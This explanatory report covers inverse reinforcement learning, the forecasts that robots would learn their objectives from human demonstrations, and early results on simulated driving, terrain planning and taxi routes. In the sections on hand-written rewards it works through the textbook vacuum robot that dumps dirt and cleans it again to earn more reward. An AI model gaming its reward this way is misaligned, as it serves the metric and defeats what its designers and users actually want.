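# Forecasts that inverse reinforcement learning would specify robot goals, and how they fared

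## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and which problem was it meant to solve?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what someone is trying to achieve from a record of what they do. The term also refers to the algorithms that attempt it. The answer is a reward function, a rule that gives each situation or action a number, and a good one gives the recorded behaviour a high total. The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998), and two years later he and Andrew Ng derived three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Roboticists took an interest because a robot that learns from reward needs somebody to supply the reward, which is hard to do by hand for a task like driving. Between about 2000 and 2020, many researchers expected robots to get their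 objectives by IRL.

### The standard model of a task

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a model of the task. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of the textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig, gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B, each clean or dirty. The robot can move left, move right, suck up dirt or do nothing.

Researchers describe such a task as a Markov decision process. For the vacuum robot its parts are these:

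- The states are the situations that can arise. The robot is on A or on B, and there are four patterns of dirt, which makes eight states.
- The actions are the four things the robot can do.
- The transition probabilities give the chance of landing in each next state, given the present state and the action. They depend on nothing earlier, which is what "Markov" means. In the textbook's world everything is certain: sucking cleans the square under the robot, and clean squares stay clean. In a real house wheels slip and people drop crumbs.
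- The reward function gives the points. The textbook awards one point for each clean square at each time step.
- The discount, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1. The model multiplies a reward by γ once for every step of delay. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and at γ = 1 a point next year is worth as much as a point now.

A policy is a rule that fixes what the robot does in each state. One policy for the vacuum robot is to suck if the square is dirty and otherwise to move to the other square. A policy can be a lookup table, as here, or a large neural network, and it can include some randomness. Its value is the discounted total of reward that it earns on average:

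V = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

Suppose γ is 0.9, both squares are dirty and the robot starts on A. It sucks, moves right and sucks again. If the points depend on the state of the floor after each action, the robot earns 1, then 1, then 2 at every later step. The total is 1 + 0.9 + 2 × (0.81 + 0.729 + …), or 18.1, and no other policy gives a higher total from that start.

Reinforcement learning is the search for a policy that earns high reward. If the transition probabilities are known, a computer can plan the best policy without moving the robot. If they are not, the robot has to try actions and see what reward follows, which Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, describe as learning without a teacher. Either way, the method takes the reward function as given, and a small change in that function can change which policy is best. Under the policy above,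 the robot keeps moving between the two squares after both are clean. This does no harm under the original reward. *Intelligent Agents* notes that if the designer subtracts a point for every movement, the same policy scores badly and a robot that stops when it has finished does better.

### Why rewards written by hand go wrong

The most direct way to automate a task is to write out the steps, which amounts to writing the policy. Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out that it is often easier to write a reward function for the overall goal and let reinforcement learning find the steps. But writing the reward function can also be nontrivial, even when the goal is easy to describe. They give the example of a robot that must use camera images to put a peg in a hole.

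The best-known example of a carelessly chosen reward is the vacuum robot. In Russell and Norvig's (1995) version, the designer measures success by the amount of dirt cleaned up, so a clever robot brings in a load of dirt every morning to have something to clean. *Artificial Intelligence*, the book in which the example appears, explains that a designer might make this mistake because people want a clean floor, but cleanness is harder to measure than the weight of the dirt in the bag. In the later version, the robot spends its whole shift cleaning up dirt, dumping it on the floor and cleaning it up again.

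Arithmetic is enough to show this, so no one had to build the robot. Suppose the robot in the two-square world has one more action, which empties its bag onto the square beneath it. The discount is still 0.9, and the robot again starts on A with both squares dirty. The table compares two policies under two rewards.

| Policy | One point each time the robot sucks up dirt | One point per clean square per step |
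|---|---|---|
| Clean A, clean B, then stop | 1.81 | 18.1 |
| Clean A, dump the dirt on A, clean it again, and so on | 5.26 | 5.26 |

The dumping robot scores much higher under the first reward. Its reasoning is sound, but the designer specified the wrong reward. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, presents the example alongside the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and a 1960 warning from the mathematician Norbert Wiener that people had better be sure of the purpose they put into a machine.

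Russell and Norvig's remedy is to reward the result one wants, here a clean floor, rather than the behaviour one expects to produce it. This stops the dumping but leaves other design questions open, even with only two squares. *Intelligent Agents* compares a robot that does a mediocre job all day with one that cleans energetically and takes long breaks. Both can produce the same average cleanliness, so a reward based on the average would score them equally, though the owner may well prefer one. The designer may also want penalties for noise and electricity use, and must then decide how much noise to accept in exchange for a clean square.

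Most of the difficulty in larger tasks is of this last kind. In The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), Jordan Alexander imagines a designer trying to write a reward for driving. The designer has to list everything that matters, such as red lights, pavements and pedestrians, and give each item a weight, including exactly how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car joining a busy motorway. A first attempt at a reward gives +1 for an action that brings the car's speed closer to that of the nearest car in the lane, and −1 for an action that widens the difference. This accounts for the need to match the traffic but omits the distances to the cars in front and behind, so the designer adds terms for those and tunes the balance by trial and error. J. Andrew Bagnell's Carnegie Mellon University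 technical report, *An Invitation to Imitation* (2015), describes designing cost functions (rewards with the sign reversed) by hand as difficult and slow.

Arora and Doshi acknowledge that in many domains a rough reward is enough to produce the expected behaviour. A game with a score hardly needs anything more sophisticated. The case for IRL rests on tasks with conflicting aims, where people can recognise good performance but can't say how much of one aim to give up for another. Driving is one such task, and housework probably is too, beyond the simplest toy models.

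### Running the problem backwards

People can often perform such tasks even when they cannot specify them. Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) starts with a learner that has no reward function but can watch an expert drive. A demonstration is a recording of a person, or a robot guided by a person, carrying out the task.

IRL infers a reward function from demonstrations, whereas reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and produces behaviour. In Arora and Doshi's formal statement, the algorithm receives a Markov decision process without its reward function and a set of trajectories, which are sequences of states and the actions the expert took in them. It must find the reward function that best explains those trajectories.

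A reward function alone does not control a robot, so a second stage is needed. In Casas's slides for a course on imitation learning, the algorithm first recovers a reward from the demonstrations, then solves the Markov decision process with that reward to get a policy. The second stage is ordinary reinforcement learning or planning.

The two-square world shows how the first stage could have caught the designer's mistake. Suppose a person steers the vacuum robot by remote control. She cleans A, moves right, cleans B and puts the controller down. Is she trying to collect as much dirt as possible? If so she did badly, because she earned 1.81 when she could have had 5.26 by dumping the dirt and starting again. Is she trying to keep the floor clean? Then she did as well as anyone could. An algorithm that assumes a competent demonstrator will reject the first reward and keep the second, and the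 robot that plans with the second has no reason to dump anything. (Other rewards fit her behaviour as well, including one that is zero everywhere, and this caused a good deal of trouble.)

Practical algorithms do not go through a list of candidates in this way. They usually assume a form for the reward, most often a weighted sum:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

Each φ is a feature, something the robot can measure in state s, such as the number of clean squares, the noise level or the distance to the next car. The designer chooses the features, and the algorithm finds their weights from the demonstrations. So IRL in this form removes only part of the manual work. An expert's driving can show how much weight to give pedestrians relative to stop signs, but only if the designer has included features for both.

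The classical version of the method also makes assumptions that don't reliably hold in a household: that the learner knows all the states and transition probabilities, that it observes the trajectories perfectly, and that the expert behaves optimally.

Ng and Russell proposed two uses for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The first was scientific. Researchers cannot observe an animal's reward function directly, but IRL might recover it from the animal's behaviour. The second, which concerns robots, was apprenticeship learning, in which a machine learns a skill from a demonstrator. The two uses differ in what should happen to the reward once it is recovered. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that a robot watching a person's morning behaviour should learn that the person wants coffee without coming to want coffee itself. They say this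 is easy to arrange by giving the robot the fixed objective of earning reward for the human.

The terminology is inconsistent. *An Invitation to Imitation* uses "inverse optimal control" for inverse reinforcement learning, describing it as the older and more widely used name, while Arora and Doshi treat inverse optimal control as a related but separate topic whose output is a policy.

### Copying the movements instead

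Behavioural cloning is a shorter way to use a demonstration. It trains a policy on recorded pairs of states and actions until, given one of those states, the policy returns the action that the person took. It involves no reward function and no second stage.

If a person steers the vacuum robot from its charging dock, round the left side of an armchair, to some crumbs under the dining table, a cloned policy will turn left where she turned left. If somebody then pushes the armchair a metre to the left, the robot will turn at the usual spot and drive into it, because the recordings didn't cover a chair in that position. If the robot had instead inferred a reward from the same demonstration, with points for a clean floor and a penalty for collisions, the reward would still describe what she wants, and a planner could use it to find a way round the right side.

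*Intelligent Agents* describes a similar case in nature. A dung beetle digs a nest, lays its eggs and fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance. If someone takes the ball away on the way back, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the nest.

The armchair example is the standard argument for IRL, and Russell and others generalised from it to claim that a reward transfers to new circumstances better than a policy does. The example is rather favourable to IRL. The inferred reward helps only if the algorithm has learned that collisions matter, which one smooth trip past an armchair may not show. The robot then needs a map, or a model of how it moves, to plan the new route. A cloned policy might also cope if the recordings included armchairs in many places. Which method works better depends on how many demonstrations people can practically collect and how well the policy generalises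 from them, and no one could know either in 2004.

### Where a robot's objective can come from

A designer who does not want to write out every step therefore has several ways to give a robot its objective:

- A person writes the reward function by hand, as with the points for clean squares.
- An algorithm infers the reward function from demonstrations. This is IRL.
- People compare behaviours. They watch two attempts and pick the better one, and an algorithm fits a reward function to their choices. This suits tasks that people can judge but cannot perform: as Alexander notes in The Gradient, anyone can tell whether a simulated figure is running properly, and hardly anyone could specify the control signals that make it run.
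- A language model writes the reward function as program code, or a vision-language model, which is trained on images and text and can answer questions about what it sees, looks at the camera images and judges how well the robot has done.
- The robot has no explicit reward at all. It imitates, by behavioural cloning or something close to it, and whatever the demonstrators were after is present only in the actions they took.

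Designers can combine these, for instance by cloning a policy and then improving it with a reward. Forecasters from 2000 to 2020 expected rewards inferred from demonstrations to be the main source. This report examines which sources robot builders came to use.

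## What was predicted, by whom and how firmly?

Stuart Russell, Andrew Ng and their colleagues argued for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) for more than twenty years, but they seldom made outright predictions about it. Often they recommended that robots get their objectives this way, or described research they planned to do. This record is hard to score because a recommendation, unlike a forecast, can be right even if nobody follows it. None of them seems to have given a year by which most robots would use IRL, or a probability that they would.

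People who recommend a method and raise money for it usually expect it to work, and some of the claims made for inverse reinforcement learning were clear enough to check.

### The technical papers, 1998 to 2004

The oldest claim is that a reward function is inherently more transferable than a policy, a point Arora and Doshi credit to Russell's three-page conference paper of July 1998. They explain that even a slight change in the environment, such as a change in how noisy the transitions are, can upset a policy. If the vacuum robot's wheels begin to slip, a rule that assumed good grip may be wrong, but a clean floor is worth as much as before. A reward also remains useful to a slightly different robot, such as one that encounters additional states, for which a policy stored as a lookup table would have no entries.

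Two years later Ng and Russell put this more strongly. In a sentence that The Gradient quotes, they called the reward function, rather than the policy, "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", without hedging. Succinctness is easy to check in the two-square world, where the reward is one line (a point per clean square) and the policy needs an entry for each of eight states. Ng and Russell were more careful about applications. In the abstract of *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* they wrote that IRL "may be useful" for apprenticeship learning, and that a key issue was the large number of reward functions that fit the same behaviour.

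In 2004 Abbeel and Ng described this view of the reward function as a presupposition on which the entire field of reinforcement learning rests. They did not argue for it, but wrote that, given the presupposition, it "seems natural" to learn the reward from the demonstrator. They did argue that rewards are hard to write. After talking to engineers in industry and applying reinforcement learning to several robots themselves, they believed that for many problems this difficulty was a significant barrier to wider use of the method. Both could drive, but they did not believe they could confidently specify a reward function for driving well. They noted that a driver's true reward might be "personal happiness", but that nobody knows how to compute that from the state of the road.

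Abbeel and Ng's alternative was demonstration. An adult who teaches a teenager to drive does some driving while the teenager watches, which they called "much easier and more natural" than explaining the reward function. This is surely right, but it leaves open what the learner should do with the demonstration, and one option is to copy it. They argued separately that blindly following the expert's path would fail on a motorway, because the traffic is different each time. That is a good reason not to replay a recording, but a weaker reason not to use behavioural cloning, in which the action depends on the current state, including the traffic.

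Abbeel and Ng proved that their robot would perform nearly as well as the expert, measured by the expert's own unknown reward, but they wrote that their algorithm "does not necessarily recover the underlying reward function correctly". The argument about transfer needs the right reward, or something close to it, but their guarantee covered only performance on the task the expert had demonstrated.

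### From driving to human values

These papers address a practical problem for engineers. In the 2010s Russell proposed a much larger use for IRL, which was to supply machines with human values. In an essay for the website Edge, he distinguished being better at making decisions from making better decisions. The vacuum robot that dumps its dirt is very good at making decisions, but its decisions are bad because its utility function (in effect, its reward function) is wrong. Russell complained that AI researchers treated the function as someone else's responsibility. When a system did something foolish, they blamed the utility function rather than the system, an excuse nobody would accept from a person.

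He gave two reasons to work on the problem. The long-range one was the danger from machines more capable than people. The "much more immediate" one was that domestic robots and self-driving cars "will need to share a good deal of ...". That is a forecast only of what the machines would need. He was tentative about how they would get it, calling IRL "one possibility", and again used the example of the morning coffee.

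Russell did not think this would be easy in practice. People are inconsistent, irrational and weak-willed, he wrote, and their values vary by region. He added that no one yet understood how much more dangerous a small error in the values becomes as the machine gets better at making decisions.

He then gave five reasons for optimism. There is plenty of data about what people do and their attitudes to it. Machines can share with each other what they learn about the values people have in common. As machines move into human surroundings, there are strong economic incentives to solve the problem. Learning what people value is probably not inherently harder than learning about anything else in the world. And a machine that starts with very broad assumptions about what people want and avoids risk should talk with them at length before it does anything serious.

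The fourth reason is probably the most questionable, and Russell gave no argument for it. A robot can detect an error in its model of a door by pushing the door, but an error in its model of its owner's wishes may go uncorrected unless the owner notices and complains.

Russell was similarly careful in *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, an interview he gave to Quanta Magazine in March 2015. Asked how one would make a machine that is provably aligned with human values, he said he was working on that question and thought "one answer" was IRL. He was looking for "some approximation" of human values, and expected that parts of them would be unclear to the machine or disputed among people. He was more emphatic about the evidence, saying that books, films and the web contain an enormous amount of information about human actions and attitudes to them, including "who wins medals, who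 goes to jail, and why".

He was also emphatic that there was a huge economic incentive to get the values right. He argued that a household robot without a fair cross-section of human values might put the cat in the oven when the children are hungry and the fridge is empty, and that one or two incidents like that would stop people buying the robots. He thought a "values industry" of some kind was inevitable.

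In January 2015 Russell had also drafted an open letter recommending more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial. Thousands of people went on to sign it, and by the end of March about 300 research groups had applied for a share of money that Elon Musk had contributed. The letter and the paper on research priorities that he wrote that year with Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark are recommendations rather than forecasts.

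### Money for a research programme

Russell received one of the grants. *AI Researcher Stuart Russell* (Kumar, 2016), written on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks, gives the recommended amount as $342,727. Russell planned to build a mathematical framework for value alignment, develop and test methods, and study how the harm to people depends on the machine's capability and on how misaligned its values are. The main technical approach was to be a cooperative version of IRL, in which a person and a robot both work towards the person's objective, which only the person knows at the start.

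The project summary includes the reservation that a machine should not take the fact that nobody has yet cured cancer as evidence that people don't really care about curing it.

Kumar also quotes Russell as saying that, since nobody seems to know how to program the right objective, "the right answer seems to be that the robot should learn" it by watching people and interacting with them. This is firmer than "one answer", although it covers more than IRL. In one of the few dated forecasts in this literature, Kumar says that people may be able to ask a domestic robot to cook a tasty, high-protein dinner by the late 2020s, but does not say when the robot will have learned not to harm the cat.

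The Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2016) announced its launch at the University of California, Berkeley, on 29 August 2016, with Russell as its head. Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, named the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy as the main funder. Its grant was for a much larger sum, $5,555,550 over five years. Open Philanthropy, in *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*, explained the grant mostly as a way to build up the field of AI safety. It said an academic centre would make it easier for researchers to learn about the subject and help establish it as part of machine learning.

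Open Philanthropy mentioned IRL once in the explanation, in a list of four topics that the centre "may focus on". The first topic was value alignment, with IRL from several kinds of source, including text and video, as an example of an approach. The others were value functions with only partly defined terms such as "health" and "death", the structure of human value systems, and conceptual questions such as trade-offs between people. This was a very weak commitment to IRL, since Open Philanthropy qualified it with both "may" and "e.g."

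Open Philanthropy was experimenting at the time with recording numerical forecasts alongside its grants so that it could later check their accuracy. For this grant it recorded a single forecast, a 50% chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and that at least one of Open Philanthropy's relevant technical advisers would consider the centre's reputation in the field reasonably good. The grant averaged about $1.1 million a year, so the forecast depended partly on the centre finding other donors. It could have come true even if IRL had failed completely.

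Russell's remarks from the week the centre opened are the closest of all these statements to a flat prediction. Popular Science's *UC Berkeley Is Investigating How To Design Robots* quoted him as saying that having designers specify the values "would probably be a disaster", and that "instead the robots will observe and learn from people". These remarks were for the press, where one would expect less hedging than in a research paper.

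### The three principles

Russell condensed his approach into three ideas, which he presented in the talks *AI: The Story So Far*, by Russell (2016) and *Provably Beneficial AI* (2017):

- The robot's only objective is to realise human values as fully as possible.
- The robot is uncertain at first about what those values are.
- The best source of information about human values is human behaviour.

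The first two are design rules, so they can be good or bad but not true or false. The third is a factual claim, and quite a strong one, because people can also tell a robot what they want or judge what it has done.

Russell worded some of his claims more cautiously in the second talk. In his 2016 slides, he described the algorithms and theorems for IRL as already in place and said that the human in the cooperative game knows the value function. In the 2017 slides, he left out the first claim, put "knows" in quotation marks and noted that the human usually acts according to the function. In both talks, he warned that people are nasty, irrational, inconsistent, weak-willed, short of computing power and unlike one another.

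Russell's 2017 talk also set out a research programme. Researchers define a formal problem, assume that the robot can solve it arbitrarily well, and try to prove that the person is better off with the robot than without it. They then gradually make the theory more realistic. For practical projects, Russell suggested an intelligent personal assistant, a smart home, and simulated worlds in which disasters could happen safely. These projects are far from a robot in a real kitchen, and the plan includes no timetable for getting there.

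Russell presented the principles to a wider public in his April 2017 TED talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI*, and published a book on the subject, *Human Compatible*, in 2019. The physicist Sean Carroll summarised the book in his podcast episode *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*. He described machines that watch what people actually do and work backwards from it to how they should behave, and he admitted that he was oversimplifying.

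In that conversation, Russell gave a good account of why driving has no agreed objective. A passenger who says "take me to the airport" does not mean no matter what. If an earthquake brings down the bridge, she does not want a 200-mile detour that gets her there an hour after her flight has left. Some taxi drivers risk catastrophe to save a little time, and others are so cautious that the passenger wants to tell them to hurry up.

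Russell's most testable statement from this period concerns the rival method. In an interview for the Carnegie Council (Woodson 2020), he said of cars that learn to behave like the human drivers in their training data, "I don't think that's going to work." He argued that human drivers cope with unexpected situations because they know what they want and how the car responds, while a system that has only learned to match inputs to outputs lacks both kinds of knowledge. He thought these situations mattered greatly because professional drivers are already so reliable. By his estimate, a taxi driver who works eight hours a day for ten years drives for about 100 million seconds and shouldn't have a single serious accident, even though a serious mistake is possible in any of those seconds.

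Russell's preferred solution was for the car to look ahead, as chess programs do, and he believed Waymo and some other leading developers of self-driving cars were doing this. So his forecast was more against behavioural cloning than for IRL. A car that looks ahead needs some way to tell good outcomes from bad ones, but engineers might write that by hand rather than use IRL.

He told Woodson that he didn't know whether his approach was the final solution, and called it "a step in the right direction". He also said that machine learning had no algorithms that account for uncertainty about how bad their errors are. His example was a program that sorts pictures into 20,000 categories. It can make about 400 million kinds of error, some much worse than others, and nobody has written down how bad each one is.

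### Six claims that can be checked

Nearly all the later statements are Russell's, so they are better evidence of what he and his collaborators expected than of what roboticists in general expected. The early papers and these later statements together contain six claims specific enough to check.

1. A learned reward transfers better than a learned policy. Ng and Russell were firm about this, but strictly they were describing the true reward function, and a robot has only the one that its algorithm inferred. Suppose a person cleans both squares of the two-square world and stops. A reward of one point per clean square explains this, and so does a reward that pays only when both squares are clean. If somebody then shuts a door between the squares, a robot with the first reward will still clean the side it is on, and a robot with the second has no reason to do anything. A fair test therefore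 takes one set of demonstrations, infers a reward and trains a copied policy from it, and then changes the surroundings or the robot. The claim is right if the robots that use inferred rewards usually cope better, and wrong if the copied policies cope as well.

2. Demonstrating a task is easier than writing a reward for it, so robots will get their objectives by inference from demonstrations. The first half is right if robot builders who could write a reward choose to collect demonstrations instead. The second half is right only if IRL became the main route to a robot's objective. If builders collect demonstrations in great numbers and train robots to copy them, the premise holds and the conclusion fails.

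3. Household robots and self-driving cars will learn human values by watching people. The people in question are going about their lives, like the coffee drinker, and may not even know that the robot is learning. The claim is right if robots in ordinary use adjust what they aim at to what they see people do. It is wrong if the makers settle the aims beforehand, however well the robots then behave. A company that fits its cars' driving style to recordings of ordinary drivers would earn part of the credit.

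4. Books, films and the web will supply the evidence. Russell was talking about where the information is, and this claim could come true without IRL. It is right if robots' judgments of what is desirable draw on text and film that people made for one another, and wrong if they depend on data that somebody collected specially for robots. A machine needs to understand language to get much out of a book, and Russell told Woodson that he expected the 2020s to be the decade in which AI researchers figured language out.

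5. Machines will treat their objective as uncertain and learn more about it while they work with people. This was chiefly a recommendation. Read as a forecast, it is right if working robots keep several candidate objectives in play, ask or hold back when the candidates disagree, and revise them when a person objects. A robot that asks a question because a programmer wrote a rule for that occasion does not qualify. If robots turn out to pursue a single fixed objective, or none, then builders did not take Russell's advice, which leaves open whether they should have.

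6. Commercial pressure will pay for the work. The claim is right if companies spend their own money on getting robots to act as customers want, and wrong if the work still depends on grants. It did in 2016. Besides its own grant, Open Philanthropy listed about $340,000 for Russell's research from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. None of these is a company. Even if the claim is right it does not favour IRL in particular, since a company with a strong incentive to get values right will pay for whichever method works.

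The second claim depends on what "main route" means. IRL counts as the main route if most of the leading robot systems got their objectives from it, and helping to tune one component is not enough. A system with no explicit objective can be judged by what its makers trained it on. Counting papers would be a poor measure, because researchers can keep publishing about a method that hardly anyone builds with. Companies disclose only some of what they do and prefer to publicise their successes, so recent surveys of robot learning are a useful check.

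The lack of a deadline is harder to deal with. As of 2026, twenty-two years have passed since Abbeel and Ng's paper and ten since the Berkeley centre opened. That is long enough to see which methods robot builders chose, but some of them could still return to inverse reinforcement learning.

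## How did apprenticeship learning work, and what did it achieve on real robots?

Working algorithms supported the early claims for IRL. Between 2004 and 2010, groups at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon applied apprenticeship learning to simulated cars, model helicopters, a four-legged robot and the routes of taxi drivers. In several of these projects, the researchers used the demonstrations for more than learning a reward, so IRL deserves more credit for some results than for others.

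### Matching the expert's totals

Abbeel and Ng used the weighted-sum form of reward, with each feature φ scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Every policy then has a set of feature expectations, the discounted totals of each feature that it produces on average, and its value is a weighted sum of those totals:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

V(π) = w · μ(π)

The dot means multiplying each total by its weight and adding the results. Two policies with the same totals therefore earn the same reward, whatever the weights are. So a robot that matches the expert's totals will do as well as the expert, even if the expert's weights are unknown.

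The algorithm first estimates the expert's totals by averaging over the demonstrations. It then goes through these steps:

1. Pick any policy and work out its totals.
2. Search for the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. The weights, taken as a vector, may have a length of at most 1, since otherwise the algorithm could widen the margin just by scaling them up.
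3. If the widest margin is no larger than a small tolerance ε, stop.
4. Otherwise use those weights as the reward, find the best policy for it by reinforcement learning, add that policy to the list and go back to step 2.

In the vacuum robot's two-square world, for example, the two features could be the share of the floor that is clean after each step and whether the motor ran during the step. The discount is 0.9, both squares start dirty and the robot starts on A. The person cleans A, moves right, cleans B and stops. Her discounted total is 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …, or 9.05, for the clean floor and 1 + 0.9 + 0.81, or 2.71, for the motor.

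Suppose the first policy is to do nothing, which gives totals of 0 and 0. The person's weighted total exceeds the robot's by the most when the weights are 0.96 for the clean floor and 0.29 for the motor. The motor weight is wrong, because she ran the motor and the idle robot didn't, so the algorithm treats running it as something she wants. The best policy for this reward cleans both squares and then drives back and forth forever.

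In the next round, the algorithm looks for weights under which she outscores both robots, and the best are 0.74 for the clean floor and −0.67 for the motor.

| Behaviour | Clean-floor total | Motor total | Score, first weights | Score, second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean both squares, then keep driving | 9.05 | 10 | 11.54 | 0 |
| The person's demonstration | 9.05 | 2.71 | 9.45 | 4.89 |

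The best policy for the second set of weights is to clean both squares and stop, as she did. She cannot outscore that policy under any weights, so the margin falls to zero and the algorithm stops.

The expert's true weights are not necessarily 0.74 and −0.67. She may hardly care about the electricity, since weights of 0.95 and −0.05 would have produced the same behaviour. Abbeel and Ng guarantee that when the algorithm stops, at least one policy on its list scores within ε of the expert under her true weights, provided that her reward really is a weighted sum of the chosen features. A designer can test the policies and pick one, or the robot can choose among them at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring its average feature totals within ε of hers. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the algorithm's "reward function" as a classifier that tells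 the expert apart from the policies found so far, which seems a fair description of step 2.

Abbeel and Ng also proved that a certain number of demonstrations is enough:

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

Here k is the number of features and δ is the accepted chance of failure. The formula does not depend on the number of states, which is encouraging for large problems, but it is very cautious. For 15 features, an error of 10% of the largest possible total and 95% confidence, it gives about 19,000 demonstrations, while the driving experiments in the same paper used one for each driving style.

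### Five ways to drive

The simulated car in those experiments travelled at 25 metres per second, faster than all other traffic. Its speed was fixed, so its five actions only steered it into one of three lanes or off the road on either side. The 15 features recorded the car's position across the road and its distance from the nearest car in its lane. One of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nice" style that avoided collisions and a "nasty" one that hit as many cars as possible. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds per style, and a person then picked a policy by inspection.

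The learned drivers resembled their teachers. The nasty human was in collision about 12% of the time and the program that learned from him about 13%, while the nice program almost never hit anything. The learned weights also made sense, with a collision weighted −0.077 in the nice style and +0.234 in the nasty one. Lane choice matched less closely, as the nasty human spent 47% of the time in the middle lane and the program 32%. Abbeel and Ng could not score the drivers against a true reward because nobody had specified one.

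The inferred reward accounted for much of the difference between the five styles. The simulator, features and learning method were the same for all five, and only the demonstration changed.

Abbeel and Ng also compared their algorithm with direct imitation on an artificial 128-by-128 grid with rewards in a few regions. Their algorithm approached the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, far fewer than three simpler imitators needed. The setup somewhat favored IRL, because the learner knew the exact transition probabilities and its 64 features marked out the regions where rewards could lie. The most literal imitator repeated the expert's action in cells where it had seen the expert act and moved at random elsewhere.

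### Learning costs for a planner

In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) started from the way engineers already built mobile robots. Perception software turns sensor readings into features of the ground, such as slope, colour and vegetation. A planner then finds the lowest-cost path across a map in which every cell has a cost. Engineers mostly turned the features into costs by hand, and Ratliff and colleagues wanted to automate that step.

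Maximum margin planning looks for costs that give the demonstrated path a lower total cost than every other path, by a margin that grows with how far the other path departs from it. A path that cuts one corner may have almost the same cost as the demonstration, but one that sets off in another direction must have a much higher cost.

There are too many paths to check one by one, so the algorithm uses the planner to find the one that most violates the margin. It artificially lowers the current costs of cells away from the demonstrated path, then plans a route. If the planner still picks the demonstrated path, the margin is already met. If not, the algorithm raises the cost of features more common on the planner's route, lowers the cost of those more common on the demonstrated path, and repeats the process.

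Ratliff and colleagues wanted to learn costs that would make a planner behave like its teacher, including on new maps. They did not claim to recover anyone's true reward. From a single example path on a satellite image, the algorithm learned to keep to roads, and from a different one it learned to stay under cover of the trees. In both cases the planner did the same on a part of the map the algorithm had not trained on.

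Ratliff and colleagues tried two alternatives to maximum margin planning on laser data from a helicopter survey. The first was a classifier that chose the next move directly, a form of behavioural cloning. It got 70% to 85% of single moves right, but its paths were poor. Even at 85%, a run of twenty moves has only about a 4% chance of containing no mistakes, if mistakes are independent. They found it hard to design good features for the classifier, so a better one might have done better. The second alternative was to have a person label regions as low, medium or high cost. The planner did worse with these costs than with the ones maximum margin planning had found, even though the person had already seen the learned costs.

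These tests used recorded maps. In 2008 David Silver, Bagnell and Anthony Stentz tested learned cost functions in the field on Crusher, a large off-road vehicle from Carnegie Mellon. The University of Washington's *Inverse Optimal Control* slides (2016) place their paper in the same line of work as maximum margin planning. In such a system, the demonstrations determine how far the vehicle should drive over one type of terrain to avoid another. Engineers supply the planner and the software that distinguishes the terrain types.

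### Predicting taxi drivers

A robot can match a demonstrator's totals and still behave very oddly. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) imagine a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match those figures by avoiding interstates and bridges on every trip except one, and driving in circles for 136 miles on that one.

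The same team dealt with this in a more technical paper, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Of all the probability distributions over paths that match the demonstrated totals, they chose the one with the most entropy, which spreads the probability as evenly as the match allows. When actions have certain outcomes, it takes this form:

P(ζ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z

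Here ζ is a path, f(ζ) gives its feature totals and θ holds the weights, so θ · f(ζ) is the path's reward. Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. If three routes have rewards of −10, −11 and −13, the model gives them probabilities of about 71%, 26% and 4%. A driver who sometimes takes the second-best route therefore does not break the model. (When actions have uncertain outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation.)

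To fit the weights, the algorithm compares the feature totals in the demonstrations with the expected totals under the model. It raises the weight of any feature that the model produces too little of and lowers the others until the totals match. Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee then also applies.

Some earlier models assigned probabilities one action at a time. Suppose three equally good routes join two places, and two of them begin with the same turn. These models give those two routes 25% each and the third 50%, although nothing justifies the difference. The maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of one third.

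Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles over twelve weeks. The road network had over 300,000 segments. The 22 features counted the miles driven by road type, speed band and number of lanes, and the turns of each kind. The algorithm learned from a fifth of the usable trips, then predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their starting points and destinations.

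| Method | Distance that matched the real route | Trips with at least a 90% match |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by estimated travel time | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-by-action model, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Inferring what drivers care about predicted about six percentage points more of the distance they drove than assuming they want the fastest route. The choice of IRL method made less difference.

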